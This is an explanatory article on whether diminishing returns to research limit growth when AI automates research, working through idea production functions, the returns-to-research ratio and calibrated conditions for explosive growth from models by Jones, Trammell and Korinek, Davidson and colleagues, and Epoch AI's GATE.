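# Do diminishing returns to research limit growth from AI-driven knowledge production?

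## What diminishing returns to research are

In the economics of growth, research has diminishing returns when each further percentage improvement in technology takes more research effort than the last. Economists have found this pattern in whole economies and in single technologies such as computer chips. Rich countries have still kept growing because they have kept adding researchers. If AI systems come to do research, better technology will also increase the supply of researchers, and the extra effort may or may not be enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

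### Why ideas drive long-run growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Buying more machines cannot explain such a long rise. A second computer helps a worker less than the first did, and every machine needs upkeep, so in an economy that only accumulates equipment, maintenance eventually absorbs all the extra output. The economist Robert Solow reached this conclusion in the 1950s and also found a way to measure the growth that capital doesn't explain.

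His measure became known as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour and the usual gauge of an economy's technology level. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting from output growth the part that added capital and labour account for. *Draft for comment*, Jason Crawford's essay on the history of growth theory, gives Solow's results for the United States between 1909 and 1949. Output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose only about 30%, and Solow credited 87.5% of the gain to technical factors. TFP also rises when firms organise work better or move capital to better uses, and an invention adds nothing to it until firms use it.

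The limit on machines does not apply to ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Romer (1990) built the theory in *Endogenous Technological Change* on this property, which economists call nonrivalry. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design at no extra cost. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, two factories and 200 workers would produce three times the original storage, so doubling every input, including engineering, would more than double output.

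Income per person in an economy therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. In Jones's illustration, a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. More researchers produce more ideas, which raise everyone's income.

### The idea production function

Growth economists describe the step from research effort to new technology with an equation, the idea production function:

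dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the technology level, which for a whole economy usually means TFP, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research effort, which economists count either in researchers or in research spending divided by the wage rate. The constant c converts effort into units of technology. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, the figure that people quote as a percentage:

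growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. The parallel research exponent, λ, describes how progress changes when more people work at the same time. With λ equal to 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. With λ equal to 0.5, doubling them raises progress by only 41%, because some of them duplicate one another's work, or because experiments have to be done in sequence and adding researchers doesn't speed them up. This loss depends on how many researchers are working now, so it shrinks if some of them leave.

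The difficulty exponent, β, describes how past advances affect later research. When β is above 0, every advance in A makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve, and reducing the number of researchers does not reverse this. Crawford reports two explanations from the literature. Samuel Kortum modelled research as a random search in which a new invention has value only if it beats the best existing one, so each success makes the next one harder to find. The other explanation is a burden of knowledge. As a field advances, its students take longer to reach the frontier and must specialise more narrowly, which makes it harder to connect distant fields.

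The sign of β determines how technology grows when the number of researchers is constant. If β is below 0, past discoveries help so much that the growth rate rises as technology advances. If β equals 0, the term in A drops out of the growth equation, and the growth rate is constant. If β is above 0, growth keeps slowing, although technology never stops improving.

Old knowledge can still help researchers when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher makes larger absolute advances as A rises, but those advances are a smaller percentage of A. If β is above 1, the absolute advances shrink too. Many papers write φ for 1−β, so β = 1 corresponds to φ = 0.

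Romer chose β = 0. He reasoned that an engineer today may have the same years of schooling as one a century ago and yet produce more because of the designs others have added since, and he made that advantage exactly proportional to A. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He knew of no recent evidence that research opportunities were diminishing, and the proportional form made the mathematics easier. He also thought that assumptions about technology levels far above the present one would make very little difference to explaining why A grows faster under some conditions than under others. He left the question of whether opportunities were diminishing to empirical work.

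Charles Jones tested that assumption against the data and rejected it. Romer's equation predicts that the growth rate rises in step with research effort, which economists call a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. According to his figures, quoted by Crawford, the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. Under Romer's equation, this fivefold increase would have raised a 2% growth rate to about 10%, but growth per person did not increase nearly that much. A companion paper, *Time Series Tests of Growth Models* (Jones 1995), calls the scale effect obviously inconsistent with the evidence.

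Jones kept Romer's account of how ideas come from deliberate research but changed the exponent so that β could be greater than 0. In the resulting semi-endogenous growth model, research still produces growth, but steady growth requires a steadily growing research effort.

### How fast research effort must grow

The required rate follows from the growth equation. Write gL for the growth rate of research effort and gA for the growth rate of technology. Each year the rising L^λ pushes gA up by a proportion λ × gL, while the falling A^(−β) pulls it down by a proportion β × gA. Growth is steady when the push and the pull cancel:

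λ × gL = β × gA, and therefore gA = (λ/β) × gL = r × gL

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. Technology growth tends towards a steady rate of r × gL. Above that rate, research gets harder faster than research effort grows, so growth slows; below it, growth speeds up. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, found an exception in a version of the model where knowledge also goes out of date. If old knowledge hinders new research strongly enough, innovation can swing between high and low periods and never settle. They present the parameter values that produce the more complex swings as a theoretical stress test and do not fit them to any real economy.

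When λ is 1, r is also about the number of times technology doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. This follows from solving the equation, which shows that A^β rises roughly in proportion to that total.

If λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a value that Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors estimated from American data, then r is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same figure in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, although they write φ instead of β. If research effort grows by 4% a year, it doubles about every 17 years. Technology then grows by 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year, and takes about 54 years to double.

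If the number of researchers stops rising, technology growth slows gradually. By the same equation, it falls to half its former rate after 25 years and to a third after 50.

Without automation, this is roughly the long-run result in the model. The share of people who work in research cannot rise for ever, so research effort can eventually grow only as fast as population. The United States has not yet reached that state. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to rising education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a growing share of the world's workers in research. None of these can continue indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

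Jones doubts that better researchers could substitute for more researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher, say, 5% more productive, then twenty years of schooling raise her output by a fixed amount. The next generation gets the same twenty years and the same gain, so the quality of researchers rises to a higher level and stays there rather than growing exponentially.

The ratio r is much easier to infer from steady growth rates than λ and β are separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 gives the same r, and the same long-run growth, as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55. The two cases differ if the number of researchers suddenly doubles. In the first, the growth rate of technology immediately doubles and then falls back quickly. In the second, it rises by 41% and falls back more slowly. Technology ends up about 25% above its old path in both cases.

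Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the estimates of Bloom and his colleagues do not show whether λ and β are both high or both very low. Jones's data rule out a β of 0 if extra researchers speed up progress, but β and λ could still both be close to 0. Ideas would then be no harder to find than before, and extra researchers would hardly matter, perhaps because research must proceed one experiment after another. In that case, adding artificial researchers would also do little for growth.

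Erdil and Besiroglu prefer the semi-endogenous account. It fits both the flat growth of recent decades and the acceleration of growth in earlier history, when better technology allowed larger populations, which produced more ideas. They concede that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to find.

### Falling research productivity and fixed returns

Economists often assume fixed returns to research, meaning that the exponent r is constant. The phrase can mislead, because a model with a constant r already includes ideas getting harder to find.

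The confusion comes from a second quantity, research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Bloom and his colleagues write long-run growth as the product of research productivity and the effective number of researchers, as Jones summarises on *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. In the numerical case above, technology grows at a steady 1.3% while research effort doubles every 17 years, so research productivity halves every 17 years. After about half a century it has fallen to an eighth of its starting value, while r has stayed at 0.32.

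Crawford compares research to a sales team. A company starts with five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year, and it doubles both its team and its sales every year. Sales growth stays at 100% a year, so growth per salesperson halves annually, even though each one still sells $1 million. Research productivity measures percentage growth per researcher, so it too can fall even when every researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology, as happens when λ = 1 and β = 1. When β is 3.1, the absolute amount also falls.

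Decades of falling research productivity are not, on their own, evidence that r has fallen, because research productivity falls even when r is constant. With λ = 1 and a constant β of 3.1, every doubling of technology multiplies the research effort needed for a given growth rate by 2^3.1, or about 8.6. If β instead rose to 4 as technology advanced, that factor would rise to 16 and r would fall to 0.25.

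### Explosive growth and the role of AI

In forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, "explosive growth" means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, which would double the economy in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold at a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. They compare output with its earlier peak so that a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

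In the mathematics of growth, the term refers to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises without limit and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 2% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25. The intervals keep halving and add up to 50 years, so the equation gives infinite output at year 50. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop being true by then.

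Neither sense implies the other. An economy that grew by a constant 30% a year would be explosive in the forecaster's sense, but its growth would be exponential rather than hyperbolic. The hyperbolic economy in the example does not grow faster than 30% a year until its 47th year.

Both possibilities arise with AI because research effort would no longer have to follow population. If AI systems supply part of L, and better technology makes those systems cheaper or more numerous, a rise in A also raises L, but β makes each further percentage gain in A harder. The main question about automated research is whether the feedback outweighs β, and the answer depends on r.

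Economists have estimated r from the work of human researchers, at the technology levels reached so far. Anyone who uses these estimates to forecast the results of automated research assumes that r will stay the same when machines replace those researchers and while technology doubles many times over. Romer could leave such distant technology levels aside because his argument depended little on them, but a forecast of explosive growth depends heavily on the value of r at those levels.

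## When automated research outruns diminishing returns

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. Older technologies had similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, ran better chip-design tools, but human engineers still had to use the tools.

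### The condition for a single technology

Take AI software as the technology and write S for its level. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on it, and that they run on a fixed stock of computer chips. Measure S so that doubling it halves the computing power that a given piece of research takes. The same chips can then do the work of twice as many researchers, so research effort L rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for L in the growth equation gives

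g = c × S^λ × S^(−β) = c × S^(λ−β)

where g is the growth rate of software and the constant c now also covers the number of chips.

Each doubling of software doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate g by 2^λ, and makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides g by 2^β. The net effect depends on r = λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially.

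Ideas can get harder to find in all three cases. In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth only if β = 0. With automated research, a fixed number of chips can sustain it at any positive β, provided λ is just as large.

The same equation shows how quickly growth changes. S grows at the rate g and enters the equation with the exponent λ−β, so g itself grows at the rate (λ−β) × g. Therefore

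dg/dt = (λ−β) × g² = β(r−1) × g²

and, starting from a growth rate of g0,

g(t) = g0 / (1 − β(r−1) × g0 × t)

### A worked example

Let β = 1 and, for illustration, g0 = 1.1 a year, a continuous rate at which software triples every year. If r = 1.2, the denominator is 1 − 0.22t, which reaches zero after about 4.5 years, when the growth rate becomes infinite. If r = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 0.22t, which reaches 2 after about 4.5 years, when the growth rate has fallen to half its starting value.

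| r | Software level after 1 year (start = 1) | Software level after 4 years | Growth rate after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 | about 40,000 | 9.2 a year |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 81 | 1.1 a year |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 23 | 0.59 a year |

With r = 1.2, software first doubles after about seven months, and each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Measured software progress in these cases would be hard to tell apart after one year, but would differ by a factor of more than a thousand after four.

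The value of r decides whether growth speeds up, but the timing also depends on the size of the exponents and the starting rate. Setting β = 1 and r = 1.2 implies λ = 1.2, which would mean extra researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the blow-up takes 5.5 years. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it takes about nine. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which corresponds to a g0 of 0.69. At that starting rate, with β = 1 and λ = 1.2, the blow-up takes about seven years.

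### Why the blow-up is not a forecast

In the example with r = 1.2, software reaches a billion times its starting level 26 days before the blow-up date. As with any hyperbolic growth, at least one of the equation's assumptions must fail before that date.

One such assumption is that the loop takes no time. In the equation, every improvement in software adds researchers at once, but in practice developers have to train, test and release a new system before it can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the example, after about 3.9 years, software doubles in less than a month. If each new generation still takes a month to train and release, progress comes in monthly steps. The steps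 can get larger, and growth can even stay faster than exponential, but only a finite number of steps fit before any given date.

The equation also keeps λ and β constant. A constant λ means doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, although its author still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

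The condition is still useful for understanding the period before its assumptions fail. If r is above 1 at today's level of technology, automated research will speed up until r falls below 1, the loop reaches a minimum time, or the chips reach a physical limit. Even a short acceleration could be large. In the example, if r dropped below 1 after three years, software would already be about 220 times better than at the start, compared with 27 times under steady exponential growth.

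### When AI does only part of the research

Now suppose that AI performs a share f of research tasks and people do the rest. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the AI workforce multiplies total research effort by 2^f, so the exponent on S in the growth equation becomes fλ − β. If the number of human researchers is constant, progress speeds up when fλ is greater than β, or

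f × r > 1

With r = 1.2, AI would have to perform more than 83% of research tasks to outrun diminishing returns. With r = 2, half would be enough. With r = 0.32, the value that follows from the economy-wide β of 3.1, even full automation would not be enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general version of this test, in which growth accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1. The numbers are the return to research (r), the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in AI capabilities, and the percentage increase in capabilities from a 1% increase in software efficiency. The test f × r > 1 is the case where the third number is 1. If the third number were 0.5, the r needed for growth to accelerate would double.

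The share f is also likely to rise as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency, the research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do. The paper's central estimates meet the conditions for both, but the uncertainty ranges extend well below 1.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can perform. In their model, the effect of automation depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the elasticity is below 1 and β is above 0, a one-time increase in the machines' share of tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because the tasks left to people limit overall progress. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase raises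 the growth rate permanently. Above 1, research can continue without people, and under fairly general conditions growth explodes without any further automation.

They also considered gradual automation with an elasticity below 1. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. But tasks that are hard to substitute can slow the process considerably. Jones and Tonetti calibrated a model with such tasks and found that automation speeds up growth only very slowly.

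### Adding capital

The software example holds the number of chips fixed. In a whole economy, better technology raises output, and firms can spend part of the extra output on more machines, including machines that do research. The following equations describe this loop:

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

dA/dt = c × K^κ × A^(1−β)

Y is output, K is capital, and L is now the constant number of workers who produce goods. The exponent σ describes how strongly technology raises output and equals 1 when A is TFP. In this model, machines perform a share α of production tasks and a share κ of research tasks. The constant c includes the remaining human researchers, whose number is also constant.

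Trammell and Korinek use a shortcut to find the condition for explosive growth in the mathematical sense. If capital stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A^σ × K^α, and solving for K gives

K ∝ A^(σ/(1−α))

Substituting this into the research equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(σκ/(1−α) − β). Growth therefore speeds up if

σκ > (1−α)β

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains the condition as the strength of a feedback loop between technology and capital. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by σ/(1−α) percent, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. A 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology by κ/β percent. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger percentage improvement in technology than the last.

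The shortcut is not a proof, because capital may not grow as fast as output when growth is explosive. Aghion and colleagues published a proof in 2019, but Philip Trammell found that its last step was wrong and supplied a correct one. Jones later gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and published the model's shorter proof as the 2026 note.

That proof tracks K^(1−α) and A^β instead of K and A. Leaving depreciation aside, the speed at which each quantity rises then depends only on the level of the other. Combining the two equations shows that A^β eventually rises at a speed of at least a constant times some power of A^β. That power is above 1 exactly when σκ exceeds (1−α)β, and A^β then reaches infinity in finite time. Depreciation does not prevent this, because it removes only a fixed fraction of capital each year, while the feedback keeps getting stronger. The condition that Aghion and colleagues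 stated in 2019 was therefore right.

### Why automating production matters so much

With σ = 1, β = 3.1 and α = 0.4, the condition requires κ to exceed 0.6 × 3.1, or about 1.9, which is impossible because κ is a share of tasks and cannot exceed 1. Even automating all research would therefore not make growth explode if machines performed only 40% of production tasks. A 1% improvement in technology would lead to a further improvement of 0.54% after one pass through the feedback loop.

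Automating production makes the condition much easier to meet. If machines do all the research, growth explodes once they also perform about 68% of production tasks. That threshold rises to 84% if they do half the research and 97% if they do a tenth. As α approaches 1, almost any research feedback is enough, because capital can then reproduce itself with hardly any human labour. More capital leads to better technology, which makes capital reproduce faster.

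Aghion and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Fully automated production causes one if technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. A Type II explosion is hyperbolic growth, which fully automated research can cause even when goods production still depends on labour, because technology raises output, output pays for capital, and capital does research. In their equations this requires β to be below 1, which is equivalent to r being above 1 because their λ is 1. Their formula for the date of the explosion also gives about 4.5 years for the software example.

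They add that a Type II explosion does not require complete automation. If machines perform half of all production tasks and half of all research tasks, and β is 0.5, growth explodes if σ exceeds 0.5. If β is 3.1, σ would have to exceed 3.1 for growth to explode at the same level of automation.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They find that automating production would raise growth dramatically under most standard assumptions, while the effect of automating research alone is less certain. With an economy-wide r of about one third, automated research cannot sustain exponential growth if the population is constant. If the population is growing, automated research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from r to r/(1−r) times the population growth rate, or from about a third to about half of that rate.

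If r were 0.8, the same formula would give a multiple of 4. So growth can still be fast when r is slightly below 1, as long as something outside the loop keeps growing.

Research could also become much faster before growth settles at its long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock's computing power has been doubling about every ten months. Computing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American output, so firms could buy far more of it before running short of labour to build it. Faster research might also lead firms to automate production sooner, and that automation could make the temporary acceleration permanent.

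Land and minerals do not change the result much if other inputs can replace them easily enough. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of income. If machines did everything else, α would be about 0.95, and with β = 3.1 growth would explode once machines did about 16% of research. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually slow growth, possibly after a long acceleration.

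### Objections and rival theories

All of these conditions assume that research follows the semi-endogenous model. Trammell and Korinek describe other models in which something other than a shortage of researchers limits growth. If experiments must be done in sequence, for example, extra researchers can raise the growth rate only up to a ceiling. Automation would bring the economy to that ceiling sooner, unless better technology also raised the ceiling.

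Other models focus on firms' incentives. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a competitor produces something better. If automated research made each invention obsolete almost immediately, inventing would bring little profit. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, machines perform the first step of each invention and people perform the second. As the machines get faster, the reward for the human step falls towards zero, and innovation tapers off.

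Jones's data do not settle which of these theories is right. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that research on any one product can get harder even if research in general does not, because firms can move to new products that still have room for improvement. If the number of product lines grows in proportion to population, growth can stay constant while the number of researchers rises.

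Aghion and colleagues also ask which causes of diminishing returns would affect machines. An AI system might absorb much more existing knowledge than a person can, which would ease the burden of knowledge. If ideas are getting scarce because researchers have already found the easy ones, AI faces the same scarcity. They also point out that physical laws constrain some essential processes. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains.

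### The case that an explosion is not imminent

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, accept that AI could make growth explode but conclude that this is not imminent. They begin with a formula from Jones in which technology grows at the rate n/(β−f), where n is population growth. Growth becomes infinite as f approaches β. The formula sets λ to 1, so this threshold is the same as the condition f × r = 1 derived above. If β were 0.66, automating 66% of research tasks would be enough to reach it, but with β = 3.1 even full automation would not be. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, a shorter version of the argument on the OECD's AI policy site, accordingly calls an explosion unlikely.

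Almeida and colleagues give AI knowledge a separate equation in their own models. In the model closest to the software example, AI makes researchers in the rest of the economy more productive, and knowledge from the rest of the economy makes AI researchers more productive. Growth explodes if the product of the two λs is greater than the product of the two βs. They set both λs to 0.8 and use a β of 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for AI, with the AI figure taken from an estimate for semiconductors. The λs multiply to 0.64 and the βs to 1.24, so growth settles at a steady rate. With population growing at 1% a year, general knowledge eventually grows at 1.6% a year and AI knowledge at 5.2%. Their simulations also show a burst of rapid AI progress, but it lasts only about ten years.

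This model lets better AI help researchers in other fields, but it leaves out the most important feedback loop for automated AI research, in which better AI directly increases the amount of research on AI itself. Adding that link with the paper's own parameter values gives AI knowledge an r of 0.8/0.4, or 2. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, AI knowledge would then explode on its own once AI performed more than half of AI research. The conclusion that an explosion is not imminent therefore depends on leaving out the link. The revised calculation is not reliable evidence for an explosion either, because a β estimated for semiconductors may be wrong for AI software.

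The omission also shows that it can matter which technologies a model connects. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to several linked research sectors and to output that firms reinvest in research. They find that growth explodes if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

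## How software, chips and reinvested output reinforce one another

Better software gets more work out of each chip, and better chips let developers run more software experiments. Both can also raise output in the rest of the economy, which pays for more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built their model around these connections and asked whether technologies that would each slow down in isolation could accelerate together.

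### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest version of the model has two technologies, and progress in each one speeds up research on the other:

growth rate of A₁ = c₁ × A₂^(s₁) × A₁^(−β₁)

growth rate of A₂ = c₂ × A₁^(s₂) × A₂^(−β₂)

The exponents s₁ and s₂ are the spillovers, which measure how much each technology gains from the other. A 1% improvement in A₁ eventually raises A₂ by s₂/β₂ percent, and a 1% improvement in A₂ eventually raises A₁ by s₁/β₁ percent. As in Jones's loop between technology and capital, growth explodes if the product of these two numbers is above 1, which means

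s₁ × s₂ > β₁ × β₂

Suppose both βs are 0.4 and both spillovers are 0.6. If the second technology stood still, the first would grow more slowly as it advanced, with its growth rate proportional to A₁^(−0.4). If both advance together and are at the same level X, each grows at a rate proportional to X^(0.6−0.4), or X^0.2, so every doubling of X raises the growth rate by about 15%.

Because the condition compares products, a technology with steep diminishing returns can still be part of an explosion if the other technology is easy to improve. With βs of 2 and 0.2, for example, spillovers of 0.7 in each direction are enough, because their product (0.49) exceeds the product of the βs (0.4).

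In AI research, software and chips also speed up research on themselves. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both, and the size of the AI workforce is proportional to S × H, where H is the amount of computing power that a dollar of chips provides. As in the software-only loop, each technology's effective β falls to β−λ, and the spillovers equal the λs. When neither technology can accelerate alone, the condition becomes

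λ_S × λ_H > (β_S − λ_S) × (β_H − λ_H)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and dividing by β_S × β_H leaves a much simpler test:

r_S + r_H > 1

The returns to research in the two fields add together. The numerical example above fits this case if β is 1 and λ is 0.6 for both technologies. Each then has an r of 0.6, which is too low for acceleration by itself, but their sum of 1.2 is high enough.

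### More output pays for more AI workers

Once AI systems can do part of human researchers' work, higher output pays for the chips to run those systems, even though it does not produce more human researchers.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues compare the economy before and after this change. Before it, the only feedback loop runs between capital and output, and diminishing returns to capital keep that loop from accelerating. Afterwards, chips supply labour to every sector, including those that improve chips and software. Growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

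The AI workforce can now grow through better software, chips that do more computing per dollar, or more spending on chips. If spending on chips stays at a fixed share of output, a 1% rise in output enlarges the AI workforce by 1%, as much as a 1% improvement in software would.

### The calibrated condition

Davidson and colleagues put numbers on these loops and arrive at the following condition for explosive growth:

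f_S × 1 + f_H × 5 + f_A × 0.53 + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI performs in one sector. The sectors are software research (S), hardware research (H), research on all other technology (A) and the production of goods and services (Y).

| Sector | Coefficient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | r for AI software |
| Hardware research | 5 | r for computer chips |
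| General research | 0.53 | economy-wide r of 0.32, divided by labour's 60% share of income |
| Production | 1 | labour's 60% share of income, divided by itself |

The coefficients measure the effect of a 1% larger AI workforce when AI does all the work in a sector. Software eventually improves by 1% and chips by 5%. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce by its own percentage, so these two coefficients equal the values of r, which come from data on language models and on semiconductors.

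General research expands the AI workforce indirectly, by raising output. A 1% increase in research effort eventually raises TFP by 0.32%, and once capital has grown in response, output is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53%, higher. The production coefficient also includes this capital response. One percent more labour raises output by 0.6% directly, and by 1% once capital has grown. The extra output pays for more chips, and the AI workforce grows in proportion.

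If AI performs only a fraction f of the tasks in a sector, the effect is multiplied by f. The left-hand side of the condition is the sum of the four effects. When the sum is above 1, a 1% increase in the AI workforce leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth accelerates.

If AI does no software or hardware research, only the last two terms remain, and they match Jones's condition for the loop between technology and capital. When research is fully automated, the earlier threshold of 68% of production tasks corresponds to an f_Y of 0.47 here, because machines already performed 40% of all production tasks.

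### How much automation would be enough

If AI performs the same share of tasks, f, in every sector, the condition becomes 7.53 × f > 1, so the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13%. If AI worked only in general research and production, the threshold would be 65%. Adding software and hardware research accounts for the whole difference.

The thresholds for automation in AI research alone vary widely:

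- 17% if AI performs the same share of software and hardware research;
- 20% for hardware research without any automation elsewhere;
- about 100% for software research without any automation elsewhere.

General research cannot reach the threshold on its own because its coefficient is only 0.53. Software research barely reaches it, and only with full automation.

The low thresholds depend mainly on hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.53. If AI did none of the hardware research but an equal share of everything else, the threshold would be about 40%. The estimate of 5 describes past progress in chips, and a lower return in future would raise every threshold that includes hardware. In the column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a hardware research task does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a production task, but the coefficients in the paper's condition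 imply five times as much. The ratio between hardware and general research is about nine, which is closer to the column's figure.

A task counts as automated in the share f only when more computing power can supply more of it without extra human work. A programmer who checks every line an AI system writes works faster than before, but her checking is still a human task and limits how much code the pair can produce.

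Growth would speed up well before the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's steady growth rate. At 8%, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.6. A 1% increase in the AI workforce then leads to further increases of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5% including the initial 1%. At 12%, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the total is about 10%.

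### From the threshold to a date

An economy just above the threshold may take many decades to explode. In the earlier software example, lowering r from 1.2 to 1.02 keeps software above the threshold but delays the blow-up from 4.5 years to 45.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, to see how long an explosion might take. AI takes over a given share of tasks in each sector at the start, and those shares then stay constant, as do the fractions of its resources that the economy devotes to each use. The simulation ends in a singularity, the date at which the equations give infinite output.

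| Share of tasks that AI performs | Left-hand side of the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

The times for 15% and 20% come from the paper's figure caption. The main text swaps them, presumably by mistake, since more automation should lead to an earlier date.

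The economy with full software automation reaches the singularity first, even though the left-hand side of the condition is lower there than when AI does 20% of the work everywhere. The condition adds up how much progress research eventually yields but leaves out how quickly it arrives. Full automation speeds up software, which is already the fastest-moving technology in the model's data. The column cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. In the 20% case, about two thirds of the feedback comes from hardware, and better chip designs help only once firms have bought the new chips.

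Some of the simulation's assumptions probably make the date too late, because AI would probably take over more tasks as it improved and firms would probably move resources towards AI once it started to pay off. The assumption of a sudden start pushes the date too early, because companies would need time to put AI into 5% of all production and research, and the six years begin only after they have done so.

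### What the authors leave out

The largest simplification is that the calibrated condition leaves out bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. According to the paper, bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI, and growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks fast enough.

They also name physical limits on building computing capacity, and tasks that AI may never take over. They present the result as a possibility, and call the six-year figure an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. The calculation shows how strong the loops could be if nothing outside the model slowed them. It does not give a probability or a date for AI reaching the required level of automation.

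### A model with ceilings and bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates reinvestment under more restrictive assumptions. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, choosing the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. More computing power allows AI to perform more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

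The technical paper on *GATE* describes several constraints on growth that Davidson and colleagues leave out of their main condition. Progress in hardware and software slows to zero as each approaches a ceiling, which for hardware is 100,000 times its starting efficiency by default. Buying chips faster raises their cost more than proportionally, about 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and waste heat limits total computing power.

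*GATE* also makes tasks hard to substitute for one another, with a default elasticity of about 0.6. Suppose AI performs 13% of tasks. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in AI workers would multiply the economy's total labour input by about 2.5, and adding more AI workers would raise it without limit. With the *GATE* default, even an infinite number of AI workers in those tasks would raise total labour input by only about 42%, and only if all the displaced people moved to the remaining tasks. Automating 13% of tasks therefore could not produce an explosion in such an economy.

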